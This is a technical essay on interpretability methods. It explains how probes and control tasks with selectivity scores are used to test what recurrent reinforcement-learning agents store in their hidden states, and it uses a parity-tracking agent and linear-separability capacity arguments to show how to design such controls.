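# Probe selectivity and control tasks for the hidden states of recurrent agents

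## Recurrent agents, their hidden states and what a probe does

A recurrent agent is a program that learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, usually a simulated one, and that carries a vector of numbers from each time step to the next. This vector, the hidden state, is the agent's memory. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its parameters so that it collects more reward but does not fix what the numbers in the vector mean. Researchers who want to know what an agent remembers therefore often train a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some quantity from the hidden state, such as the agent's position in a maze. Accurate predictions do not by themselves show that the agent has worked out the quantity and stored it.

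However, a probe is itself trained, so it may compute part of the answer instead of reading it from the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this concern about probes on language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. High accuracy can mean that the vectors encode a property, or only that the probe has learned the task. They proposed a control task, with random labels that a probe can only memorise, and a score called selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Both were developed for words and sentences rather than for agents that act over time.

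### One step of a recurrent agent

At time step t the environment delivers an observation o_t, which may be an image, a row of sensor readings or a single bit. The agent combines it with the hidden state from the step before and with the action it has just taken:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1})

The policy, the part of the network that selects actions, then takes h_t as input and assigns a probability to each available action. The agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives the next observation. The weights of f stay the same throughout an episode. The first step has no earlier state or action, so the designer supplies a starting vector for the state and a blank for the action.

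In the simplest recurrent network f is a weighted sum passed through a squashing function σ such as the hyperbolic tangent:

h_t = σ(W_h h_{t−1} + W_o o_t + W_a a_{t−1} + b)

Most agents use a more elaborate cell, either the gated recurrent unit (GRU) or the long short-term memory (LSTM), in which learned gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step. An LSTM passes two vectors to the next step, an output vector and a cell state, and studies differ in which of these they probe.

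Some well-known recurrent agents seem to leave the term a_{t−1} out of the update. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026) noted this in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, which compared several ways of feeding the action into the update, by addition as above or by multiplication. One of their examples is the recurrent Q-network that Hausknecht and Stone described in 2015. The omission matters a good deal for a probe because an agent that receives its own last action can add up its moves to track its position, whereas an agent without that input has to infer its movement from changes in what it sees.

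### Partial observability and the parity agent

An environment is partially observable when the current observation does not determine its state. A policy without memory is generally suboptimal in such an environment (*Hidden States as Value Gradients*, 2026), because situations that look alike may require different actions.

We will use one small example throughout. An agent sees a stream of 0s and 1s and earns a reward of 1 if the count of 1s is even when the stream ends, and 0 otherwise. On some steps the agent chooses the bit, and on the others a fair coin flip determines it. Allchin (2026) ran this task as an experiment in *When Does Reward Teach State?*. The agent was a GRU with 128 units, and it controlled each step with probability one half. It saw every bit, whether it controlled the current step, and how much time remained, but not the running parity.

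If the agent controls the last bit and knows the parity so far, it can always win by emitting a 1 when the count is odd and a 0 when it is even. If the coin supplies the last bit, the outcome is equally likely to be even or odd, whatever came before. The best agent therefore wins 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent of its episodes. A random player wins 50 per cent, two thirds of the optimum. The agent's choices before the last step don't affect these odds, but it must track the parity throughout to choose the last bit correctly.

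The history is everything the agent has observed and done up to step t. After four steps it might be the string 1, 0, 1, 1, together with a record of which bits the agent chose. The latent variable z_t is the quantity the experimenter knows from the simulator and wants to predict. Here it is the parity, which for that string is odd, odd, even, odd. The hidden state h_t is what the network has computed from the history. An episode normally begins with a fresh hidden state, though *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes a common exception, in which agents that have to adapt to a new task as they act keep their memory across several episodes, and the history then continues past the reset.

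The belief is the probability distribution over the environment's states given the history. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write out how an ideal observer updates it after action a_{t−1} and observation o_t. For a finite set of states the rule is

b_t(s′) ∝ O(o_t | s′) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a_{t−1}) · b_{t−1}(s)

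where T is the probability of moving from state s to s′ and O the probability of the observation in the new state. The sum carries the old belief forward through the environment's dynamics, the factor O reweights it by how well each state explains the new observation, and a final division makes the probabilities add up to one. Like the hidden state, the belief at step t depends only on its previous value, the last action and the new observation. It is also a sufficient statistic for control, meaning that an agent that knows the belief gains nothing by going back to the full history. Hence the common view of a recurrent network as an approximate belief filter.

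The parity agent's belief is trivial because the bits it has seen determine the parity, so it assigns all the probability to one value. Noise makes the parity uncertain. Suppose a coin supplies every bit and the agent misreads each bit with probability 0.1. After ten bits, even an ideal observer would guess the parity correctly with a probability of only (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, about 55 per cent. A probe for z_t could do no better on average, however good the agent's memory, so the sensible target would be the belief. The form of the target also matters. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) constructs a linear recurrent filter that exactly reproduces the belief when the environment changes state deterministically, but the filter represents it as logits, raw scores that a nonlinear step turns into probabilities. A linear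 probe trained to output probabilities could miss part of what such a filter holds.

### Training and scoring a probe

The experimenter first freezes the agent's weights. The agent then plays episodes while a script records its hidden state h_t and the simulator's z_t at every step. The experimenter fits the probe, a supervised model that predicts z_t from h_t, on some of the episodes and measures its accuracy on the others. A linear probe for parity computes a single weighted sum of the entries of h_t and predicts even or odd from its sign. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe adds at least one hidden layer with a nonlinearity between h_t and the output.

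A probe's raw accuracy means little unless it is compared with the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If the parity is even on 60 per cent of the recorded steps, a probe that ignores h_t and always answers "even" is right 60 per cent of the time. Allchin reports the gap, which is accuracy minus the majority-class rate, and the recovery, which is the gap divided by one minus the majority-class rate. In this example, an accuracy of 0.8 gives a gap of 0.2 and a recovery of 0.5.

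Allchin collected 60 to 150 fresh episodes at each of three lengths (16, 32 and 64 steps) and fitted linear probes on 70 per cent of them, with no episode divided between the fitting and test data. Agents trained with A2C, used here as a deliberately weak learning algorithm, earned about two thirds of the best possible reward on parity, the same as random play, and the probe's gap was 0.01 to 0.02. Agents trained with PPO, a stronger algorithm, earned about 0.8 of the best possible reward, with gaps between 0.13 and 0.20, and their results varied widely between training runs. The network was large enough for the task, since the same kind of GRU predicted parity without error when he trained it directly on the correct labels, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. The shortfall therefore lay in what the agents had learned from reward, though a gap of 0.20 alone does not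 show what the PPO agents had learned instead.

For a continuous quantity, such as distance or speed, the probe is a regression and the baseline is the error of a constant guess. For example, *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) uses ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, to probe an LSTM drone controller that has to resume control after a temporary override. The probe is trained on flights from 250 random seeds and tested on flights from 250 others. Its score is one minus the squared error on standardised targets, so a perfect probe scores 1 and guessing the mean scores about 0.

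### A position decoder from 2016

Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) describe an early probe of recurrent agents in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*. Their agents received first-person colour images of a three-dimensional maze and earned reward for reaching a goal. To test whether an agent's hidden state encoded its location, the team divided each maze into squares and trained a linear classifier to predict the agent's square from the hidden units of its last LSTM layer. The classifier's errors were not used to train the agent. One agent had no memory, so its classifier used the last layer of the image-processing network instead. The accuracies below are for the highest-scoring agent of each kind, over 100 test episodes.

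| Maze | Squares | No memory | LSTM | Two-layer LSTM, extra inputs and depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 50 | 64.3% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
| Large, fixed goal | 135 | 55.6% | 80.4% | 94.0% |
| Small, moving goal | 50 | 51.8% | 51.1% | 85.5% |
| Large, moving goal | 135 | 30.0% | 33.4% | 72.4% |
| I-shaped maze | 77 | 42.2% | 87.8% | 62.3% |

The 95.4 per cent accuracy far exceeds the 2 per cent expected from guessing uniformly among 50 squares, but the agent without memory provides a stricter baseline. In the small fixed maze, the classifier decoded position 64.3 per cent of the time from that agent's network, which sees only the present image. Mirowski and colleagues take this to mean that the image encoder had memorised the maze in its weights. The views may equally have differed enough for the classifier to learn on its own which view belonged to which square. Either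 way, only the accuracy above 64.3 per cent can count as evidence of memory, and even that is uncertain because the networks differ in more than memory. In the small maze with a moving goal, the plain LSTM gave no advantage over the agent without memory.

In the I-shaped maze, the two-layer agent with depth prediction scored higher than the plain LSTM agent (269 points against 203), although its exact position was harder to decode (62.3 per cent accuracy against 87.8). Mirowski and colleagues suspect that a good policy need not distinguish opposite arms of this maze, because they look nearly alike and need the same turns.

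The method has changed little since. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used ridge regression on a 512-unit GRU state to decode a foraging agent's past and future positions. The decoder beat a baseline built on average displacement up to 50 to 100 steps in either direction. But they had also trained the agent to output its own position as a side task, and when they trained it on reward alone, the above-chance decoding disappeared.

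### Three ways to be right about parity

Suppose a probe on the parity agent reaches 90 per cent accuracy on held-out episodes in which even and odd are equally common. This accuracy could have at least three explanations.

The hidden state h_t may encode the parity of the 1s seen so far. If so, the update f has already computed it, and the probe only has to find a direction along which the value of h_t switches with every 1 and stays the same with every 0.

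The hidden state may store recent bits, which the probe combines. Suppose a network copies its last eight inputs into h_t, along with the step number, but does no counting. A sufficiently flexible probe can still learn to compute the parity of those eight bits, which are the whole history for the first eight steps of an episode. If the bits are fair coin flips, the probe is always right up to step eight and right half the time afterwards, so its accuracy over a 16-step episode is 75 per cent. Hewitt and Liang state the limiting case, in which a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding of the input. A hidden state that kept every bit would support accurate probes for parity, the count modulo seven and any other function of the bits, even though the agent had computed none of them.

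The label may also correlate with something else in the state, such as the step number. For example, suppose a half-trained agent picks a 1 whenever it has the choice. Three quarters of its bits are 1s, so the parity tends to be odd after one step, even after two and odd after three. Over the first four steps, a probe that reads only the step number is right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with a majority-class rate of 54 per cent. The next action can also correlate with the label. The policy reads h_t, so h_t always encodes the next choice in some form, and at a final step that a good agent controls, that choice is a 1 exactly when the parity is odd. A probe trained on such steps may detect the decision and find nothing like a running count earlier in the episode.

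Correlations of this kind can be large. In *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), a study of language-model agents, a linear probe predicted an internal quantity that changes with the number of actions since the model wrote its plan. The probe explained 85 per cent of the variance on unseen tasks (an R² of 0.847), while a baseline given only the step number explained 58 per cent. The hidden states did add information beyond the step number, but the probe's score alone would greatly overstate how much.

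All three raise a probe's accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot show which of them, or what mixture, produced a result. Studies of agents have begun to address this in their design. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probes the cell state of an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and compares each probe with another that receives only the observation, to see how much the probe itself can compute.

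### An agent's state and a word vector

Hewitt and Liang probed vectors for words in sentences, and their control task gave each word in the vocabulary one random label. Three features of a recurrent agent complicate applying this method to its hidden states.

A hidden state summarises a history, and the same observation can follow very different histories. There is therefore no ready-made vocabulary in which to give each entry a random label.

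Successive samples are dependent because f computes each hidden state from the previous one. A thousand steps from one episode may carry little more information than a few dozen well-spaced ones.

The agent's policy determines which histories occur in the data. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore define their measure of how hidden states relate to beliefs under the distribution of histories that this policy produces.

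## Control tasks and the selectivity score

Hewitt and Liang designed their control task for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word a tag such as singular noun, past-tense verb or adverb. Most English words nearly always take the same tag. A probe that can identify which word a vector came from can therefore learn from its training labels that "dog" is a noun, and label it correctly even if the network does not distinguish nouns from verbs.

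Hewitt's blog post on the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, illustrates the problem with a toy language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. The network emits only two symbols and does not separate R from S. A probe that sees only the symbols therefore confuses R with S, and its errors show that the network does not distinguish them. If the vectors also carry the identity of each word, the probe can memorise which words are R and which are S, and its accuracy no longer shows that the network fails to make the distinction.

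### Building a control task

A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and a token is one occurrence of it, so "the cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four types. To build a control task, the experimenter draws one label for each type at random from the 45 tags in the corpus. Hewitt and Liang drew each tag with its probability in real text, so that common tags stayed common. If "the" gets the adverb tag, every "the" in the corpus is labeled an adverb. The experimenter then trains a new probe of the same kind, with the same settings and on the same vectors, to predict the random labels, and measures its accuracy on held-out sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random labels.

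Hewitt and Liang require the labels to have structure and randomness. Structure means that a type has the same label in every sentence. Randomness means that the experimenter draws each type's label independently, so the label of "cat" doesn't help predict the label of "dog". No network can have learned these random labels during its own training, but a probe can still learn them by storing one label per type, since each type keeps its label in new sentences.

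Control tasks need a small change when the label set varies between sentences. In Hewitt and Liang's second task, the probe predicts each word's grammatical parent, and the possible labels are the positions in the sentence. Their control task therefore randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: always attach the word to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

### Why shuffling the labels is a different test

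Many descriptions of control tasks omit their structure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. But if every example gets its own random label, the training labels carry no information about the test labels. Any probe, however large, will therefore score about chance on held-out data, and "selectivity" is just accuracy on the real task minus chance.

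In the parity example in *Refit the Probe* (2026), the control shuffles whole label sequences between input sequences. The control probes average between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes score 99.97 per cent or more. This 50-point difference shows that the probes found something real, but a probe with a thousand times the capacity would have produced the same difference. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), on image generators, also permutes the targets and calls this a control task. It says that held-out performance should stay at chance.

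*Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark one fixed random answer out of four. Each question is its own type, so a probe tested on new questions can only guess, even though this control looks closer to the original. The paper treats selectivity above 25 points as evidence that its result is not an artefact of the probe family. With this control, such a score shows only that accuracy on the real task is well above chance.

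An experimenter can measure a probe's capacity by training it on shuffled labels and scoring it on the same training data. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) does this and uses the training accuracy to measure the probe's complexity. When the probe is scored on held-out data, shuffling the labels mainly guards against leaks and lucky splits.

The choice of control can change a result considerably. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looks for a trace that memorised text leaves in language models. Its shuffled-label control scores near 0.5. A second, structured control is meant to measure how easily a probe can tell the sequences apart, and it scores about 0.7 in one model and 0.8 in another. With only the shuffled-label control, the study would have counted the difference between 0.5 and these higher scores as memorisation.

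Shuffling labels within groups tests more narrowly whether a probe detects anything beyond group membership. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning, when patched into another run, recovers the right answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, which makes the position the type. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link with individual states. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this second control by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve (where chance is 0.5) in one model and 0.263 in another, so they separate successes from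 failures at the same position.

### The ceiling on control accuracy

A probe cannot know the random label of a word that it never met in training. Let s be the share of test tokens whose type occurs in the training data, and c the accuracy of guessing on the remaining tokens. A perfect memoriser is right on all the tokens it has met and on a fraction c of the others, so the ceiling is

s + (1 − s) · c

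If 95 per cent of test tokens have familiar types and the most common label covers 15 per cent of tokens, the ceiling is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.15, or about 96 per cent. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters reaches this ceiling by returning the stored label for a known word and the most common label for any other.

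If no test word occurs in the training data, s is zero and the ceiling falls to c. The control task then can't measure anything, but the probe can't use memorised words on the real task either. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the characters in a word, splits its data this way instead of using a control task. The split prevents the probe from relying on memorised word types, but the probe can still compute the answer from other information in the vector.

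### The results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers of LSTMs that process each sentence in both directions. They trained their probes on vectors from ELMo's first layer, using 39,832 sentences. The MLPs below have one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and the bilinear probe scores a pair of words by a weighted product of their vectors.

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
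|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical parent | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent | MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

One sentence in the paper reports a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe, but the paper's table lists that figure for the version with dropout.

The accuracies of the linear probe and the MLP differ by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random tags. The MLP can learn the random tags for more than 90 per cent of tokens, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Even the linear probe gets 71.2 per cent of the random tags right. A probe can label many tokens correctly by memorising the tags of the few common words that make up much of any text. Hewitt and Liang raised the MLP's selectivity by using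 a much smaller hidden layer or the right weight decay, but dropout rarely helped.

The two probes also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling nouns from adjectives, but it often mistook singular names ending in s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural ones. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it had combined a cue for plurals with a cue for names, a combination that ELMo itself may not make. They based this on reading the errors and did not test it.

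The negative score in the last row means that the MLP learned the random rules slightly better than English syntax. This is possible because a control task contains no ambiguity. Pimentel and colleagues object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, so a probe trained on the control task never needs the context. They also object on information-theoretic grounds to penalising memorisation at all, although *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that selectivity and the criterion Pimentel and colleagues propose tend to favour the same probes.

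### Reading a selectivity score

Low selectivity shows that the probe could have reached much of its accuracy by memorising. It does not show that the probe did so, or that the property is missing from the vectors. High selectivity is more encouraging because it makes memorising by type unlikely. But the probe may have reached the right answer in other ways, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. In the parity example of the previous section, a probe could also exploit the step number, and a control task that assigns labels by observation would not detect this.

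Very different pairs of accuracies can also give the same selectivity. Accuracies of 97 and 71 give a selectivity of 26, and so do accuracies of 60 and 34. The highest selectivity a probe can reach depends on the number of labels. With two equally common labels, as in parity, a control probe that learns nothing still scores 50 per cent, so even a perfect probe cannot be expected to exceed a selectivity of 50 points. With 45 tags, the limit is much higher. It is therefore safer to report both accuracies and to compare selectivity only between probes on the same task.

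A selectivity score depends on both the probe and the representation. To solve the control task, a probe has to identify the word from its vector and then recall the word's label, and the first step depends on what the vector contains. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on the second, although its accuracy on the real task fell slightly, from 97.2 to 96.6 per cent.

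On accuracy alone, the first layer seems to represent parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang offer another explanation for its higher accuracy. Word identity is probably easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and the probe may use word identity to predict the tags. The selectivity scores fit this explanation but don't prove it, and *Designing and Interpreting Probes* concludes that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better.

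### Continuous targets

A probe for a continuous quantity has an error rather than an accuracy. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, replace the subtraction with a ratio:

error reduction = 1 − task error / control error

A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does no better on the real targets than on the control targets scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score.

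Suppose a linear probe predicts an agent's distance from a goal with a mean squared error of 2, and the same kind of probe has an error of 8 when each type is assigned a random but fixed distance. The error reduction is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. An MLP might have errors of 1.8 and 2.4, which give 0.25. The MLP is more accurate on the real task, but it fits random distances nearly as well. The error reduction also depends on the error measure. With root mean squared error, the linear probe's errors become 1.41 and 2.83, and its error reduction drops to 0.5.

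Liétard and colleagues used the ratio to test whether language models encode geography, by predicting a city's coordinates from the vector for its name. Their best error reduction on cities was 0.666, but the predictions were generally off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, which is accurate enough to identify the continent. A ratio can also look good because the error on the control task is large. When a linear probe predicted the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of the six models (0.372) despite having the largest error on the real task, because its control error was even larger.

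Their control permutes the targets among the cities, so it has the same weakness as a shuffle. Because each city is its own type, the score measures improvement over uninformed prediction. The ratio would account for memorisation, as selectivity does, only if the random values belonged to types that recur in the test data.

### The objection from prompting

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which selectivity contradicted other evidence about a probe. Their probe places a learned prefix before the input to GPT-2, a language model whose weights stay frozen, and GPT-2 outputs the tag without a separate classifier. They compared it with an MLP and a linear probe on both the trained model and a copy with randomly reset weights. A good probe should fail on the copy, which has learned nothing about language.

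| Probe | Real tags | Real tags, reset weights | Control | Control, reset weights | Selectivity on trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 | 19.80 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 | 24.43 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 | 40.81 |

Of the three probes, the prompting probe did best on the trained model. On the reset copy, it barely beat the 12.58 per cent baseline of always giving the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little on its own. Yet it scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, which made it the least selective.

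Li and colleagues blame the control task's assumption that random labels guarantee the representation contributes nothing. If that were true, control accuracy would depend only on the probe and be the same for any representation. They tested this by running the control task on the reset copy, and all three probes did much worse. The prompting probe's accuracy fell to 7.66 per cent, close to the 6.58 per cent achieved by always giving the most common label. They conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

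A defender of the score can accept this conclusion. The probe learns the random labels in training, but it needs the network's vectors to tell words apart. Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task, which invites the reading that Li and colleagues tested. But their paper also states that the probe must identify each word from its vector, and the blog post defines selectivity for "a probe family for a given representation". *Amnesic Probing* (2020) supports this account, noting that deleting from the vectors whatever the control classifiers rely on also erases the ability to tell arbitrary words apart. If resetting GPT-2's weights makes words harder to identify, control accuracy should therefore fall. Resetting need not make words harder to identify in every network, since Hewitt and Liang found that an untrained LSTM made them easier to memorise.

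The defender can also deny that the prompting probe is a weak learner. For tagging, its prefix has 200 virtual tokens, each with its own learned key and value (vectors that GPT-2's attention uses) at each of the 12 layers. Each vector has 768 numbers, so the prefix has about 3.7 million trainable parameters. Li and colleagues warn that the prefix may learn the task, and suggest that it works by steering the trained network's own computations, which noise in a reset network would prevent. If so, the probe's failure on the reset copy shows only that it needs a working network. The 74.48 per cent suggests that it can memorise once it has one.

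I find this reply convincing for comparisons between probes on one representation, but it weakens comparisons between representations. Suppose two agents encode their position equally well, but one also keeps a detailed record of its recent observations. If the control task assigns labels by observation, the same probe will memorise more of those labels from that agent's hidden states and have lower selectivity, although the encoding of position is no worse.

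## Building a control task for a state that carries a history

In text, the same words recur across sentences, so a control task can give each word type a random label. An agent's inputs rarely recur, so the designer has to decide which hidden states count as the same type and share a label. Hewitt and Liang's requirements of structure and randomness still apply, so a probe can learn the labels only if the hidden state identifies the type and the probe has the capacity to memorize each type's label. The choice of types therefore determines what a control score measures about the agent.

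### What can serve as a type

The current observation is the closest match to a word. For the parity agent, the types would be the bits 0 and 1, and half of all random draws would give both bits the same label, making the control trivial. In a maze, images almost never repeat exactly, so the designer would have to group them, for example by the square the agent stands on and the direction it faces. A high control score shows that the probe can recognise the current view and recall a label for it. This control would have been useful for the 2016 position decoder, which may only have matched views to squares. But the score does not measure memory, since a probe could score just as high on an agent that kept only the last image.

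If the time step is the type, all states at step 5 share one label across episodes. A high control score then shows that the probe can decode the time step from the hidden state. This is probably true for the parity agent, because it receives the remaining time as an input.

The last m inputs form a sliding window over the episode. A high control score shows that the state records those inputs and that the probe can map each combination of them to an arbitrary label. This tests one rival explanation for the parity probe's success, that the state stores recent bits and the probe combines them. The choice of m sets how far back the record must reach.

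The simulator state is all the information required to continue the episode, such as the agent's square and heading and the position of every movable object. If each simulator state is a type and gets one random label, a high control score shows that the hidden state identifies the simulator state. But the type must not be the same as the probe's target. Suppose the target is the agent's square, and each square also gets one random label. If the agent encodes its square perfectly, a linear probe can learn the random labels perfectly too, so the best possible representation has a selectivity of about zero. If parity is both target and type, only four labellings are possible: the parity itself, its opposite and two constants. Each value of the target should therefore cover many types, as "noun" covers many words.

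*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) probes world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment will change, for physical quantities such as angles and speeds. Its control probe tries to predict shuffled targets from the true simulator state instead of the network's internal vector. Because the control doesn't use a world model, one control error applies to every model in the same environment. This avoids the problem Li and colleagues found, that control accuracy depends on the representation. However, the control cannot show how easily a probe could memorise targets from a particular model's vectors. With shuffled targets and a split by episode, it mostly measures the error of an uninformed guess.

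The most fine-grained type is the whole history. With fixed weights and a fixed starting vector, each history produces exactly one hidden state. A high control score would therefore mean that the state kept enough information to tell every history apart, but in practice the score can rarely be high.

### Whole histories rarely repeat

Suppose an episode consists of 16 fair coin flips and the experimenter records 5,000 training episodes. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible histories at the last step. The probability that a given test history occurs at least once among the training episodes is

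1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^5,000 ≈ 0.073

With five equally likely labels, control accuracy can be at most 0.073 + 0.927 × 0.2, or about 26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent from guessing. With two labels, the maximum is 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from guessing.

A control score of 22 per cent would therefore look like evidence of a selective probe, although a lookup table of unlimited size could have scored only four points higher. The experimenter would need about 196,000 training episodes before 95 per cent of the test histories had also appeared in training.

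Pooling the steps of an episode hides the problem because it averages early steps, at which the control works, with late steps, at which it can't. After eight steps there are only 256 possible histories, and the training data will contain practically all of them. Averaged over all 16 steps, 78 per cent of test histories also appear in the training data, and the ceiling with five labels rises to 83 per cent. The ceiling should therefore be reported separately for each step.

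The agent's behaviour also changes the ceiling. If three quarters of the bits are 1s, as with the half-trained parity agent, some histories become common, and about 52 per cent of the 16-bit test strings would also occur in training. Two agents with equally good memories could get different control scores for this reason alone. Strictly, the history also includes which bits the agent chose, which raises the number of possible histories to as many as 4¹⁶, more than four billion.

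### With few types, a linear probe can learn any labels

Having too few types causes the opposite failure. A 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover gives the number of ways to assign two labels to a set of points that a linear classifier can reproduce. It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning roughly that no small group of them happens to line up.

Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, set out the argument. Let C(n, p) be the number of labellings of p points in n dimensions that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. Now add one more point. For some of the old labellings, the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, and a slight tilt then puts the point on either side, so each of these labellings yields two new ones. For the others, the new point's side is already fixed, and each yields one.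 Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(n − 1, p) labellings of the kind that doubles. Hence

C(n, p + 1) = C(n, p) + C(n − 1, p)

and the solution is

C(n, p) = 2 · Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} (p−1 choose i)

A linear probe normally has a bias term, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. The bias acts as an extra coordinate fixed at 1, so a hidden state with d units counts as n = d + 1 dimensions. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the corresponding sum as an upper limit for any set of points, in general position or not. When p = 2(d + 1), the sum includes exactly half of the binomial coefficients in its row, so the probe can separate exactly half of all labellings. For a state with 128 units, that happens at 258 points.

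The share of random labellings that a linear probe can separate falls abruptly around this number. By the same formula, a probe on 128 units can separate every labelling of up to 129 points, more than 99.9 per cent of labellings at 200 points, about 97 per cent at 230 and about 3 per cent at 290. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) points out that the curve approaches a step as the dimension grows.

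A control with one random label for each of 16 time steps, or for each of the 50 squares in the small maze, is well below that limit. If each type corresponds to roughly one point, even a linear probe can fit the random labels. Low selectivity is then due almost entirely to the small number of types rather than to the agent.

A small case also shows that random labels need not be harder to learn than the real ones. For four points in a plane, the formula gives 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different ones. If the coordinates are the last two bits, these exceptions are the parity of the bits and its opposite. When the real label is parity, a linear probe on a plain copy of the two bits can therefore learn every labelling except the real one and its opposite.

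The states of a trained network are rarely in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the theorem to points that occupy only part of the space, and find that the capacity depends on the dimension of the points' linear span. A one-dimensional curve that winds through many directions therefore has a high capacity. If the states of a 128-unit agent vary in only 20 directions, the half-way point falls from 258 types to 2 × 21 = 42. Slight numerical noise makes almost any set of recorded states span all 128 dimensions, so it is sensible to count only the directions with enough variance for a regularised probe to use.

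A state that only copies the last eight bits is an extreme case. Its 256 patterns span only eight dimensions, so a linear probe can separate practically none of their random labellings, while a large enough MLP could learn any of them. A linear probe would therefore score high on this control only if the state stored the bits and also spread combinations of them over many directions.

### A type that occurs in many contexts

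So far each type has been a single point. But the state after the bits 0110 also depends on everything that came before them, so the type "last four bits are 0110" covers many points. The probe has to give them all the same label, which is harder than labelling one point.

Rotondo and colleagues calculated how much harder. They arranged the points in groups of k, required each group to share a label, and placed the groups at random. For pairs of points whose overlap is ρ (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles), the half-way point in n dimensions lies at approximately

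p = 2n / (3 − 2Ψ), where Ψ = (2/π) · arctan √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

Here Ψ is the probability that a random boundary leaves both points on the same side. For n = 129, the capacity is the usual 258 types when the two points coincide, about 200 when their overlap is 0.9, about 162 when it is 0.6, and 129 when the points are unrelated. Their formula for larger groups gives 2n/k when all k points in a group are at right angles to one another. If each type occurred in ten unrelated states, the capacity would be about 26 types.

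These averages assume that the groups point in random directions. An agent's states are more orderly, because the same input weights write the latest bit into the state every time. If all states that follow a 1 shift in one common direction, a linear probe can find that direction in any context. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how fast capacity can fall, and the control score still needs to be measured.

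### How many types to choose

The two calculations give a design rule. Nearly all test examples should belong to types that also occur in the training episodes, so that memorisation is possible. There should also be several times more types than 2(r + 1), where r is the number of dimensions the hidden states span, so that memorisation is difficult.

With the 16 coin flips and 5,000 training episodes, the designer can adjust the number directly by using a window of the last m bits. The table counts only steps where the window is full.

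| Bits in window | Types | Training examples per type | Test examples with a familiar type | Ceiling with two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4,063 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 256 | 176 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 6 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 0.9 | 60% | 80% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.08 | 7.3% | 54% |

For a linear probe on 128 units, windows of 10 to 12 bits satisfy both parts of the rule. An MLP needs more types. With 1,000 hidden units, it could separate about 2,000 types even if training adjusted only its last layer, so its window should have 12 bits.

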